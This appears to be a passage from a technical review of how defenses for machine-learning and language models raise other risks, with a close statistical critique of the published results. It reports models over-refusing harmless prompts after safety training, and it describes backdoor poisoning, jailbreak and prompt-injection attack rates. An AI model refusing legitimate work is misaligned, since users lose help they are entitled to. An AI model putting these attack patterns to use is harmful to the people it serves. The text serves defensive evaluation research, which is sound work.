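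*Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses a better set of measurements. For its Enron test, it reports the shares of prompts for which the model gives the correct full email address, the correct part before the @ sign, and the correct domain, along with the average of the three. It also reports how often the model refuses to give any address. If the share of correct addresses rises and the refusal rate falls, a likely explanation is that the model has become more willing to answer. If the share rises but the refusal rate stays the same, the model has probably become better at producing the right address.

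The average should not be reported alone, however, because a model that always got the domain right and the rest wrong would have a leakage rate of 33% without revealing a single usable address. Even a complete, correct address does not prove that the model memorized it. Many companies build addresses from employees' names in a fixed pattern, and a model that has seen a few examples can work out others. An attacker can still use an address found this way, but it does not show that training data has leaked. For this reason, *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early set of trustworthiness tests for GPT models, left Enron's own company addresses out of its test.

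Broken answers can distort the scores in another way. DAMA, a method of editing a model's parameters to reduce gender bias, raised a Llama 2 model's misuse score from 0.691 to 0.915, which suggests that the model had almost stopped refusing harmful requests. But it also raised the exaggerated safety score from 0.796 to 0.955, which suggests that the model refused nearly all harmless ones. A model is unlikely to have become more permissive and more cautious at once. The original model was a plain text predictor without chat training, and a possible explanation is that many answers were irrelevant or incoherent. A judge could count an incoherent answer as a failure on both tests, because it neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with a harmless one. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened, and evaluators should do this whenever two opposite risks rise together.

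### What five runs can and cannot show

The t-test in CrossRiskEval measures variation between seeds. A significant result means that the difference would probably appear again if someone ran the same prompts with new seeds. It doesn't show whether the difference would appear with other prompts, which an attacker is free to use.

In the Mistral leak, each version of the model had the same leakage score, to three decimal places, in all five runs, so running more seeds after the first added almost no information. If the scores were exactly identical, s would be zero and the t-statistic would be undefined. The real uncertainty comes from the choice of names and addresses, which the test doesn't account for.

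A rough calculation suggests that the leak is real anyway. Meng and colleagues do not state how many addresses they tested, but *aiXamine* uses 400. With 400 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference between 33.8% and 54.1% is

√(0.338 × 0.662/400 + 0.541 × 0.459/400) ≈ 0.034,

so the rise of 20.3 percentage points is about six standard errors. With only 100 prompts it would still be about three. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both models got the same prompts, the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

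Many of the other changes are much less convincing. In over two fifths of the controlled comparisons, the score moved by less than two percentage points, and a change that small can be highly statistically significant if the runs barely vary. For example, Safe Unlearning lowered the larger Llama's score on one of the multiple-choice bias tests from 0.590 to 0.579, which would be 11 answers in a test with 1,000 questions. The original model scored the same in every run, and the defended model's standard deviation was 0.0014, so t is about −18. Unbias raised Gemma's leakage score by more, from 0.520 to 0.632, but the original model's standard deviation between runs was 0.256, so the rise is weak evidence of a real change.

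Even if no defense had changed anything, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight significant results on average, roughly half of them increases. Meng and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five pairs of runs, this would raise the required size of t from 2.78 to about 12, and some of the 128 significant results would no longer be significant.

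Still, such false positives cannot explain the overall pattern, because 128 is far more than eight. A more serious problem is that "no change at all" is an easy hypothesis to reject. Any change to a model's parameters will alter some answers, and when the runs are nearly identical, even a few altered answers can be statistically significant. The 128 results are strong evidence that defended models behave differently from their originals on these prompts, but weaker evidence that the differences are large enough to matter to an attacker.

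### Small baselines

A relative change can look large when the original risk was close to zero. NPO raised Gemma's score on direct questions about stereotypes by 300%, from 0.0021 to 0.0084. These scores are consistent with a test of 95 questions asked five times each, in which case the model failed to refuse once in 475 answers before the defense and four times afterwards.

But a large RCR on a small baseline is sometimes a real warning. Safe Unlearning raised Gemma's score on direct privacy questions from 0.0236 to 0.3121, an RCR of 1,222%. If the test had 280 questions, which would fit the scores, the number of questions Gemma didn't refuse rose from about 7 to 87. A reader needs the raw scores to distinguish this case from the previous one, since the floor ε only helps when the baseline is below it.

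RCR also treats rises and falls unequally. A risk can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit, so averages of RCR skew toward increases. On the same privacy questions, Safe Unlearning lowered the score by 31% on the smaller Llama and by 15% on the larger one. But the average RCR over the three base models is a rise of 392%, due entirely to Gemma. The average rise in absolute terms is 6.8 percentage points. Meng and colleagues publish the raw scores and standard deviations for both sets of models, so readers can calculate the absolute changes themselves.

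### Comparison with ordinary retraining

Meng and colleagues used mathematics training as a control for four of the rises. For two of them, both involving misuse, the raw scores show how much of the rise is due to the defense itself.

On the smaller Llama, the misuse score rose from 0.371 to 0.502 after NPO but fell to about 0.350 after mathematics training, the control. The defended model therefore scored about 15 percentage points above the control, compared with 13 above the original model. On Gemma, the task vector raised the misuse score from 0.190 to 0.297, a rise of 10.7 points, while mathematics training raised it to about 0.228, a rise of 3.8 points. The difference of 6.9 points is a better estimate of the defense's own effect than the full 10.7.

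The control in the Gemma case is only an approximate match. Meng and colleagues applied the task vector by shifting the parameters directly, but the control was an ordinary training run, so the two may disturb the model in different ways. A closer control would shift the parameters by the same amount in an unrelated direction.

More importantly, the controls cover only four of the 83 rises. For the others, particularly the small ones, they don't separate the effect of the defense from the effect of any retraining. That distinction is very important for judging whether a type of defense is at fault, but less so for an operator deciding whether to deploy a particular defended model, since the model is riskier whatever the cause.

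### How stable the results are

The two versions of the paper report on the same published models, so comparing them gives an unplanned test of reliability. Some results were similar, such as the rise in the Mistral model's leakage, which was 51.9% in *From Defender to Devil?* and 60.1% in the revision. Others changed considerably, such as the rise in misuse that DAMA caused on the smaller of two Llama 2 models, which was 72.4% in the earlier version and 32.4% in the revision.

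The earlier version reported a statistically significant rise of 100% in the defended Mistral model's privacy agreement risk, but in the revised scores that risk fell by 27%, from 0.458 to 0.334. The revision also appears to have swapped the labels of the two multiple-choice bias tests. For Beaver, a model with safety training, the earlier version lists a 31% fall under bias recognition, while the revision lists it under bias agreement.

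New scoring rules or corrected mistakes in the revision could explain these differences. But a t-test over five seeds did not indicate that the Mistral result might reverse. Choices of settings, scoring and labels can shift a result by more than the random variation that the test measures. Independent replication with the same models would be more informative than running more seeds.

### Which conclusions hold

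The strongest finding is that a defense can substantially raise a risk it was not designed to affect. Three effects are large enough to withstand most of these objections: the Mistral leak, the rise in misuse after NPO on the smaller Llama, and Gemma's failure to refuse direct privacy questions after Safe Unlearning. For the rise in misuse, a control also makes ordinary retraining an unlikely explanation. The cause of the Mistral leak is less certain, because the refusal rate during the attack could explain part of it.

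The figure of 83 out of 166 is much less informative. It depends on the choice of models, risks and scores, and it counts a change of one percentage point the same as a change of thirty, so it is not the probability that the next defense will cause harm. The comparisons are also far from independent. For example, four of the five published privacy defenses started from the same Llama 2 model, so a peculiarity of that model could affect all four.

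There is moderate evidence that fairness defenses tend to have worse side effects than safety defenses. The pattern holds in both sets of models, and one of the two fairness methods in the controlled set was unlike any in the published set. But two or three methods of each kind are few to base a general rule on, especially when DPO and Safe Unlearning differ so much from each other. Meng and colleagues trace the side effects to groups of neurons that influence two risks in opposite directions, which may eventually explain such differences.

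Because a defense's effects can reverse between base models, a developer who changes the base model has to repeat the tests rather than rely on published results for another model. It is better to decide in advance how large a rise in risk would be acceptable than to test only whether a rise is statistically significant.

All the defended models are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the nine scores leave out many risks, including prompt injection and false statements. Meng and colleagues also excluded filters that inspect a model's input or output, because filters leave the model itself unchanged. Their results concern only risks that arise inside the model, so they don't show how often an attacker can make a guard model block harmless users or exploit a flaw in its code.

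## Why training against one risk changes another

Behavioral tests can show that a defense raised another risk, but not why, so they are little help in deciding which risks to test next. The first systematic explanation came from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. In December 2023, Duddu and colleagues proposed that defenses change how much a classifier overfits and memorizes its training data, and that many attacks exploit those two properties. Later work has tested this idea on a language model and looked inside language models for parts that influence two risks at once.

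### Overfitting and memorization

A classifier overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Duddu and colleagues measure overfitting as the difference between the two accuracies. Memorization, by contrast, concerns a single record. For record i, with input xᵢ and correct label yᵢ in a training set S, it is

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without record i].

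A value near one means the model gets the record right only because it was trained on that record, while a value near zero means it would have got the record right anyway by learning from similar ones. A model can memorize a few unusual records and still be as accurate on new data as on its training data, so a small accuracy gap does not rule out memorization.

Membership inference works when a model behaves differently on records from its training data. A backdoor, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data, works better when the model easily memorizes the planted examples. Any defense that changes what a model memorizes can therefore change these risks too. Differential privacy, for example, reduces memorization and so makes membership inference harder. Outlier removal, which defends against poisoning by deleting unusual training records, can make membership inference easier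 because the retrained model memorizes other records instead, and these become easier to identify as training data.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

The standard example is adversarial training. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six versions of it on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make the model misclassify it. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on the training images. The best-known form of adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst slightly altered copy of each image:

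minimize over θ the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x̃), y) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss, y for the correct label, and r for the most any pixel may change. In effect, each training image becomes a neighborhood of images with the same label. The model learns to give the same answer throughout that neighborhood, but much of this stability does not carry over to new images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an adversarially trained model correctly classified 96.1% of altered training images but only 46.6% of altered test images.

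That gap gives an attacker a simple test of membership: alter the image and check whether the model still gets it right. If half the images come from the training set, the accuracy of any such test is

A = ½ + ½ × (share of members called members − share of non-members called members).

For the adversarially trained model, this gives ½ + ½ × (0.961 − 0.466), or about 75%. The undefended model correctly classified all the unaltered training images and 95% of the unaltered test images, so checking for correct answers is only 52.5% accurate. Altering the images first would not help, because the undefended model misclassified every altered image in both groups.

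Song and colleagues used the model's confidence in the correct label, which is more informative than whether the answer was right. Their best attack was 57.4% accurate on the undefended model and 75.7% accurate on the adversarially trained one. Random guessing is 50% accurate, so the attacker's advantage over guessing grew about 3.5-fold. The largest increase, 4.5-fold, was on a set of face photographs.

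The measured side effect also depended on the choice of attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the usual attack, which uses unaltered images, improved only from 57.1% to 58.3% after adversarial training. The attack on altered images, which Song and colleagues designed for defended models, reached 64.5%. An evaluator using only the usual attack would have seen little of the side effect.

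Several more experiments support the explanation. When Song and colleagues used altered copies for only half of the CIFAR-10 training images, attack accuracy was 67.2%, between the results for ordinary and full adversarial training. Attack accuracy also rose when they allowed larger alterations during training. In another test, they removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained both kinds of model. Confidence on the removed images changed more for the adversarially trained model than for the undefended one. Measuring this change comes close to measuring memorization directly.

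Three training methods that aim to guarantee robustness did not raise the risk of membership inference on Fashion-MNIST. Those models fitted even their own training data poorly, with accuracies of 75% to 90%, and membership inference was at most 52.7% accurate, lower than for the undefended model. When Song and colleagues applied one of these methods to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, few enough for the model to fit, attack accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. The defense's effect on privacy therefore depends on how closely the model fits the altered training data, and a poor fit may even improve privacy.

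All these figures are averages, and some records are much more exposed than others. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that average attack accuracy can severely understate the danger, and proposes scoring each record by how likely it is to have been in the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the strongest attack was 69% accurate on one image category and 91% on another.

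### A guideline for predicting side effects

Duddu and colleagues break overfitting and memorization down into eight factors. Three describe the data: the number of training records, the number of attributes in each, and the length of the "tail" (how many categories have few examples). Another is whether the model relies on stable attributes, which remain informative when the data changes. Three more concern training: how smoothly the loss varies, how far training records lie from the boundary between categories, and how distinguishable the model's outputs are between training records and other records, between groups of people, or between models. The last factor is capacity, roughly the number of parameters.

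They recorded from the literature whether each defense becomes more or less effective as a factor increases, and whether each risk rises or falls with it. A researcher can then predict a side effect by looking for factors that the defense and the risk share. If the defense's effectiveness and the risk move in the same direction as a factor increases, that factor suggests that the defense raises the risk. If they move in opposite directions, it suggests that the defense lowers the risk. When factors disagree, the researcher decides which one dominates and then checks the others by experiment. The entries for adversarial training and membership inference are as follows.

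| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | + | − | Lower |
| Length of the tail | − | + | Lower |
| Number of attributes | no entry | no entry | None |
| Reliance on stable attributes | + | − | Lower |
| Smoothness of the loss | + | no entry | None |
| Distinguishability of training records | + | + | Higher |
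| Distance from the boundary | + | − | Lower |
| Capacity | + | + | Higher |

Four of the six shared factors point in the wrong direction, so weighting all six equally would give the wrong prediction for the best-known interaction. The guideline predicts it correctly only if distinguishability outweighs the other factors. Giving it that weight is reasonable because most inference attacks exploit distinguishability directly, while the amount of data and the model's capacity usually stay the same when a developer adds a defense. But researchers already knew the answer in this case. Duddu and colleagues found that the guideline's predictions match most published interactions, but this is weak support because they had compiled the entries from much of the same literature.

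Duddu and colleagues' two new predictions are better evidence. One was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from its outputs. Such training makes the outputs for different groups more alike, and reconstruction exploits the differences. On census records with ten attributes, the average reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, making the attack less accurate, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. The researchers also predicted that the benefit would disappear with more attributes, and it did. The error was 0.93 for both models with 20 attributes, and 0.95 and 0.94 with 30.

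Duddu and colleagues' other prediction was that explanations, which report how much each attribute influenced a decision and can help reveal discrimination, would leak facts about the training data as a whole. They tested how accurately an attacker could tell from the explanations whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 attributes the attack was 65% to 81% accurate, depending on the explanation method, and with 35 attributes it was 50% to 60% accurate. Across model sizes, accuracy rose from about 50% for the smallest network to between 70% and 74% for the largest. These results show that explanations leak information, but not how much releasing them adds to the risk, because the study compared the attack with random guessing and not with an attacker who sees only the model's predictions.

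Duddu and colleagues chose these two cases because they already had the software for them, and they state that their framework suggests correlation, not causation. The framework also has too few relevant factors to predict some interactions with confidence, including the effect of differential privacy on poisoning, on which earlier experiments had disagreed.

### Private training against a backdoor

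Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) measured this effect on a language model in *AMULET*, which presents their software library for testing such interactions. They adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, to classify short texts as positive or negative. Their simulated attacker inserted a trigger into some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records a label it chose. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing test texts that the trained model gives that label.

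The defense was differentially private training, with either a strict privacy budget (ε = 1) or a looser one (ε = 8).

| Poisoned records | No defense | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training, a defense meant to protect privacy, stopped almost all of the backdoor attack when 67 training records were poisoned, but almost none of it when 3,367 were (5% of the training data). An evaluator who tested only one of these amounts would have concluded either that private training prevents backdoors or that it is useless against them. Testing only one amount could be just as misleading about a harmful side effect, so evaluators need to vary the strength of the attack as well as its type.

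Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern with the group-privacy bound. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record to a factor of e^ε. Changing k records means applying that limit k times, so, leaving aside the small term δ,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

for training sets D and D′ that differ in k records. An attacker who wants to make an outcome τ times as likely must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ records. The guarantee is strong for one record and weakens quickly as the group grows.

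The bound explains the direction of the result but not the numbers. Suppose a privately trained model with no poisoned data gives the attacker's label to 2% of the texts with the trigger. Raising this to 98.6% is about a 49-fold increase, which the bound allows after four changed records when ε = 1, since ln 49 ≈ 3.9. The protection at 67 records was therefore much better than the guarantee. A likely reason, which Waheed and colleagues also give, is that 67 records are a small set of outliers whose effect the noise can hide. Thousands of records that push the model in the same direction have a large combined effect, even though the training limits the effect of each one.

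The defense also lowers the model's accuracy, from about 96% without it to 94% with ε = 8 and 88% to 90% with ε = 1. At 67 poisoned records, the looser budget, ε = 8, therefore gave nearly all the protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The protection from ONION, a backdoor defense that deletes words that look out of place, did not depend on the number of poisoned records in the same way. ONION kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every amount tested.

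### Attribute inference and model theft

Waheed and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects two other risks, with less clear results. One is attribute inference, in which the attacker tries to work out something that is not in the model's input, such as a person's race. The guideline weakly suggested that this risk would decrease. On census records, the attack's accuracy instead rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex, but both changes are smaller than the five percentage points they treat as meaningful.

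On face photographs, the attack's accuracy at inferring race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one strength of adversarial training but fell back to 67.8% at a higher strength, and the results varied considerably between runs. Its accuracy at inferring sex fell slightly. Adversarial training also worked badly as a defense on these photographs. At the strength with the highest attack accuracy, the model classified only 33% of adversarial examples correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a successful defense would affect attribute inference.

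The other risk was model theft, in which an attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. Waheed and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. As adversarial training became stronger, fidelity rose from 95.3% to 98.3% on census records and from 92.4% to 96.2% on clothing images. On CIFAR-10, it first fell from 83.9% to 78.9%, then rose to 86.8%. The researchers suggest that the defense may make models easier to copy by making their behavior more predictable, but call for further study.

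Their evidence is weaker than the rising figures suggest, because this experiment includes no copies of undefended models for comparison. Their separate test of outlier removal does include such copies, and their fidelity was 99.1% on census records and 86.5% on CIFAR-10. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives little reason to think that adversarial training made theft easier on those two datasets. On the face photographs, fidelity reached 99.7% only when the defended model's accuracy had fallen to 66%, and a model that has learned very little may be easy to imitate.

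### Neurons that influence two risks

Overfitting and memorization explain attacks that recover training data better than they explain other side effects in language models. For example, the unlearning method NPO made a small Llama model more willing to help with illegal acts, and an attacker can ask for such help without identifying any training record. Meng and colleagues investigated a different explanation, that the two risks depend on some of the same neurons. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text.

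They studied seven of the side effects they had found in their controlled experiments. In five cases the defense had raised another risk, though in one of these only slightly, and in two it had lowered another risk. For each risk they chose a token, a word or piece of a word, that indicates risky behavior, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They then scored each neuron n by its contribution to the probability P of that token:

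Attr(n) = v̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(αv̄)/∂v] dα,

where v̄ is the neuron's normal activation. In practice, this means raising the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the token's probability. Meng and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 prompts and ranked the neurons. They kept as many of the top neurons as it took for the effect of altering them to level off, which was between 0.3% and 2.2% of the neurons they ranked.

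Next they took the neurons that were on the lists for both risks, and raised and lowered the activation of each one separately. They call a neuron "conflict-entangled" if raising its activation increases one risk and reduces the other. Each case had between 30 and 185 of these neurons. Their number does not predict a side effect, since the defense had lowered both risks in the case with 185. How much defense training changed their activations matters more. In the four clear cases of a raised risk, training had changed the activations of conflict-entangled neurons 1.1 to 2.2 times as much as those of neurons that push both risks in the same direction. In the two cases of a lowered risk, it had changed the conflict-entangled neurons less.

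To test whether these changes contribute to the side effect, Meng and colleagues ran the defended model but reset the conflict-entangled neurons to their activations in the original model. In the small Llama model, NPO had raised the probability of the token for misuse from 0.238 to 0.309, and resetting 83 neurons brought it back to 0.241. Across the five cases where a risk had risen, resetting undid between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. As a control, they reset the same number of other neurons with similar activations from the same layers. This undid at most 3.5% of the increase, so the effect depends on which neurons are reset.

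### Freezing the neurons during training

Meng and colleagues then used the finding to change the defenses. Their method, Conflict-Aware Freezing, keeps the parameters that feed into and out of the conflict-entangled neurons at their original values throughout defense training, while the other parameters change as usual. Training continues until the defense meets the same target as before. They measured the result with the full risk scores, not the probability of a single token.

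| Model and defense | Raised risk | Neurons frozen | Increase undone by resetting | Increase undone by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 52 | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 1B, NPO | Misuse | 83 | 94.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 82 | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 165 | 83.9% | 196.4% |
| Llama 8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 82 | 49.2% | 100.0% |

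Freezing reduced the raised risk in all five cases, offsetting between 35% and 196% of the increase. The frozen models also scored slightly higher on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, than models with the ordinary version of the defense. The misuse result is probably the most useful in practice, since freezing lowered that score from 0.502 to 0.419. The 100% offset for bias recognition means much less, because the defense had raised that score by less than one percentage point.

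A figure above 100% means that the risk ended up lower than in the original model. On Gemma, the privacy agreement score was 0.319 originally, 0.377 after the ordinary defense and 0.262 after the frozen one. Preventing the defense's damage could only have returned the score to 0.319, so freezing must also have changed what the rest of the model learned. Results on the large Llama model also suggest this, because freezing undid far more of the rise in privacy agreement than resetting did, though the two tests use different measures. Meng and colleagues report no control in which they froze other neurons, so some of the benefit may come from restricting the training, regardless of which neurons are frozen.

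The experiments are good evidence that changes to these neurons contribute to the side effects, because resetting them reduced the increase and resetting similar neurons did not. However, they do not establish a general cause. In most cases much of the increase remained after the reset, so other parts of the model must matter too. Meng and colleagues also selected only seven of the many interactions they had found, and they describe the neurons as "one possible pathway". None of the seven involves extracting email addresses, so the most striking side effect, the leak in the Mistral model, still has no tested explanation.

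Freezing also requires developers to know which risk they want to keep from getting worse, because the method finds neurons by comparing two named risks. Developers still need an evaluation to find a side effect before they can use freezing to reduce it.

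## Defenses that make some targeted attacks easier

A defense can also raise the risk it targets if it makes a model comply with requests that the undefended model would refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, using 11 jailbreak defenses on six small open models. They gave the models about 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe test prompts, without adding any jailbreak. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and the acceptance rate is the share of unsafe requests that a model did not refuse. The experiment therefore measures how a defense changes a model's response to direct unsafe requests, the simplest form of attack.

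Without a defense, Llama 3.1 accepted 7.5% of the unsafe requests. It accepted 31.5% with self-paraphrasing, in which the model rewrites a request and then answers its own version, and 25.6% with a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Yet the safety prompt cut the acceptance rate from 31.5% to 7.5% on a Phi model and from 28.0% to 10.6% on a Mistral model. The most effective defense was Self-Defend, which makes a model check the request for harm before answering. With it, every model accepted 8.5% or less of the unsafe requests, but the Mistral model refused 81% of the safe XSTest prompts.

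### Which rises are real

Zhang and colleagues give the number of unsafe requests as 250, but 7.5% of 250 is not a whole number, and most of the rates fit 199 or 200. On that basis, Llama accepted 15 of 200 requests without a defense and 63 of 200 with self-paraphrasing. The usual test for a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p̄ is the proportion in both groups combined. Here p̄ = 78/400 = 0.195, so z = 0.24/0.0396 ≈ 6.1. If the defense had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

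A paired test would be more suitable because the model answered the same requests both times. It would use only the requests whose outcome changed. The published rates do not give the number of such requests, but they do limit it. In the least favorable case, the model accepted 63 requests it had previously refused and refused all 15 it had previously accepted, which gives z = (63 − 15)/√(63 + 15) ≈ 5.4. The rise is therefore clear under either test.

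The acceptance rate rose in 22 of the 65 combinations of model and defense. Only five of those increases pass the 5% threshold of z = 1.96 by the first formula. The table lists these five and, for comparison, one that does not pass.

| Model | Defense | Accepted without it | Accepted with it | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Self-paraphrasing | 7.5% | 31.5% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Safety-priority prompt | 7.5% | 25.6% | 4.9 |
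| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Retokenization | 18.1% | 33.2% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Retokenization | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 | Self-paraphrasing | 11.1% | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Llama Guard | 18.1% | 20.1% | 0.5 |

A Bonferroni correction for 65 tests raises the threshold to about 3.4. The first three rows still pass, though the third barely does. Llama Guard's apparent rise on DeepSeek is only four requests, from 36 to 40. Even if four requests had switched from refused to accepted and none had switched back, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

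### Rises that a filter cannot cause

The rise with Llama Guard would be suspicious even without the calculation. In this experiment, Llama Guard inspected the model's answers and blocked those it judged unsafe. Because such a filter only removes answers, it cannot raise the acceptance rate for a fixed set of answers if the judge counts a blocked answer as a refusal.

The four extra acceptances must therefore come from the test. The model may have answered differently when run again, or GPT-4o-mini may have labeled similar answers differently. The rate also appeared to rise on Gemma, from 11.1% to 13.0% with Llama Guard and to 12.0% with Self-Exam, in which the model checks its own finished answer.

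These impossible rises indicate the size of the test's error. If a blocking filter can appear to add two percentage points, a two-point rise with any other defense is weak evidence of a real effect. Seven of the 22 rises are about that size or smaller. For output filters, evaluators can remove this error by saving the undefended model's answers and running the filter on those saved answers.

The argument applies only to filters that do nothing except block. A defense can raise the acceptance rate if it also changes the model's output, for example by adding a safety instruction to the input or by making the model answer again after blocking its first answer.

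### Explaining the larger rises

Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing performs badly because it often preserves the harmful intent of a request. This explains why the defense might fail to help, but if the rewritten request were only as harmful as the original, Llama would refuse it about as often. The rewriting would also have to remove something that normally prompts a refusal, such as blunt wording, to cause a fourfold rise. The experiment did not test whether it does.

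Many of the accepted requests may have received useless answers, which would make the results less alarming. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 8% with the safety-priority prompt. With self-paraphrasing, its score for following simple, checkable instructions fell from 75% to 18%. A model this impaired might neither refuse a dangerous request nor help with it, as may have happened with DAMA, the method of reducing gender bias.

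Retokenization, which splits words into unusual pieces to disrupt attacks, probably made the models worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Llama accepted more unsafe requests but also fully refused 25.3% of the safe ones, up from 4.8%. On DeepSeek, full refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 18.3%. If the defense had only made the models more permissive, these refusals should have fallen.

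*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on a model's input, found similar rises with real jailbreaks. Without defenses, four of its six models refused all 100 single-message attacks. ASR was higher with the defense than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense, and every defense made at least one model easier to attack. On the four models that had refused every attack, ASR rose by at most 11 percentage points.

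An ASR of zero cannot fall, so these four models could not have shown any benefit from a defense. With only 100 attacks, their true rates may have been slightly above zero, so one or two successes with a defense are weak evidence of harm, although 11 would be strong evidence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) handled the same problem by setting aside two standard collections on which undefended models had almost no successful attacks.

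On the harder attacks the paper used instead, a safety reminder in the prompt roughly halved the attack success rate on both models tested, as did spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. The paper's own defense, which checks both inputs and outputs, reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 74.3% to 45.0%. Prompts and filters therefore do not generally make jailbreaks easier, but a defense that works on one model can make them easier on another.

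### Training that teaches the wrong cue

The largest reported reversals come from training against prompt injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared undefended models with versions trained by StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ teaches a model to distinguish instructions from marked-off data, and SecAlign uses preference training for the same purpose. The paper also tested Meta SecAlign, a later version.

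| Model | Defense | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | None | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% |

Their explanation is shortcut learning. If certain words appear in most of the training attacks but few of the harmless examples, a model can reduce its training error by reacting to those words without learning what makes an instruction hostile. It will then miss attacks that avoid the words and refuse harmless text that contains them. Li and colleagues had already found such false refusals when they inserted single words into harmless prompts.

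The refusals of harmless text fit the explanation well. All the harmless samples were technical documentation containing words such as "override" or "bypass". The StruQ version of Llama refused 21 of 30 samples on general topics and 22 of 31 on security. The SecAlign version refused only one of the 30 general samples but 14 of the 31 security ones, so it appears to have learned a narrower cue, the combination of such a word with a security topic.

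*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes training changes that should weaken such cues. Its developers found that ordinary SecAlign made larger models much less useful. They then placed the injected instructions at random positions, so that position no longer revealed an attack, and used the model's own responses as training examples. In Li and Zhao's tests on 97 agent tasks, the SecAlign version of Llama completed 63.9%, compared with 86.6% for the undefended model. Meta SecAlign, on the newer Llama 3.1, completed 85.6%.

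Shortcut learning is a less convincing explanation for the fall in refused attacks. The undefended Llama model already refused most of these attacks, and it would have kept refusing them if training had only added a reaction to certain words. Training must also have weakened whatever produced the refusals, perhaps because so many of its examples reward the model for carrying out instructions. Li and Zhao did not vary the training data to test either part of the explanation. Improving a model's grasp of harm might not fully solve the problem either, since *Safety Paradox* found a correlation of 0.80 across its 30 open models between accuracy in judging harmful content and susceptibility to one class of attack.

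### Whether the comparison was fair

StruQ and SecAlign are designed to stop prompt injection. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on both defenses, known handwritten injections succeed against StruQ close to 0% of the time, but automated searches for attack text succeed about 60% of the time. Many of Li and Zhao's attacks were instead harmful requests with a misleading justification or in disguised text. Neither defense trains a model to refuse its own user. If refusals of these requests did fall, the defense increased the risk of jailbreaking, but its effect on prompt injection is a separate question.

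The scoring has a related problem because Li and Zhao count an attack as detected only if the model refuses. If the model instead ignores a planted instruction and completes the user's legitimate task, as StruQ was designed to make it do, they count the attack as missed.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Li and Zhao ran a larger set of prompts and kept 289 attacks for the main comparison. They chose 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they had succeeded against several defended models. They did not look for attacks that an undefended model complied with and a defended one refused.

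Such a selection can create a large gap between equally safe models. Suppose two models each independently refuse 60% of attacks. The first refuses and the second complies on 24% of attacks. In a test of only those attacks, the first would score 100% and the second 0%. Li and Zhao acknowledge that they designed their selection to show what kinds of failure occur, not to estimate overall performance. The falls from 82.7% to 37.4% and 26.7% therefore show that defended models fail on some attacks that undefended ones resist, but not that they are more vulnerable on average.

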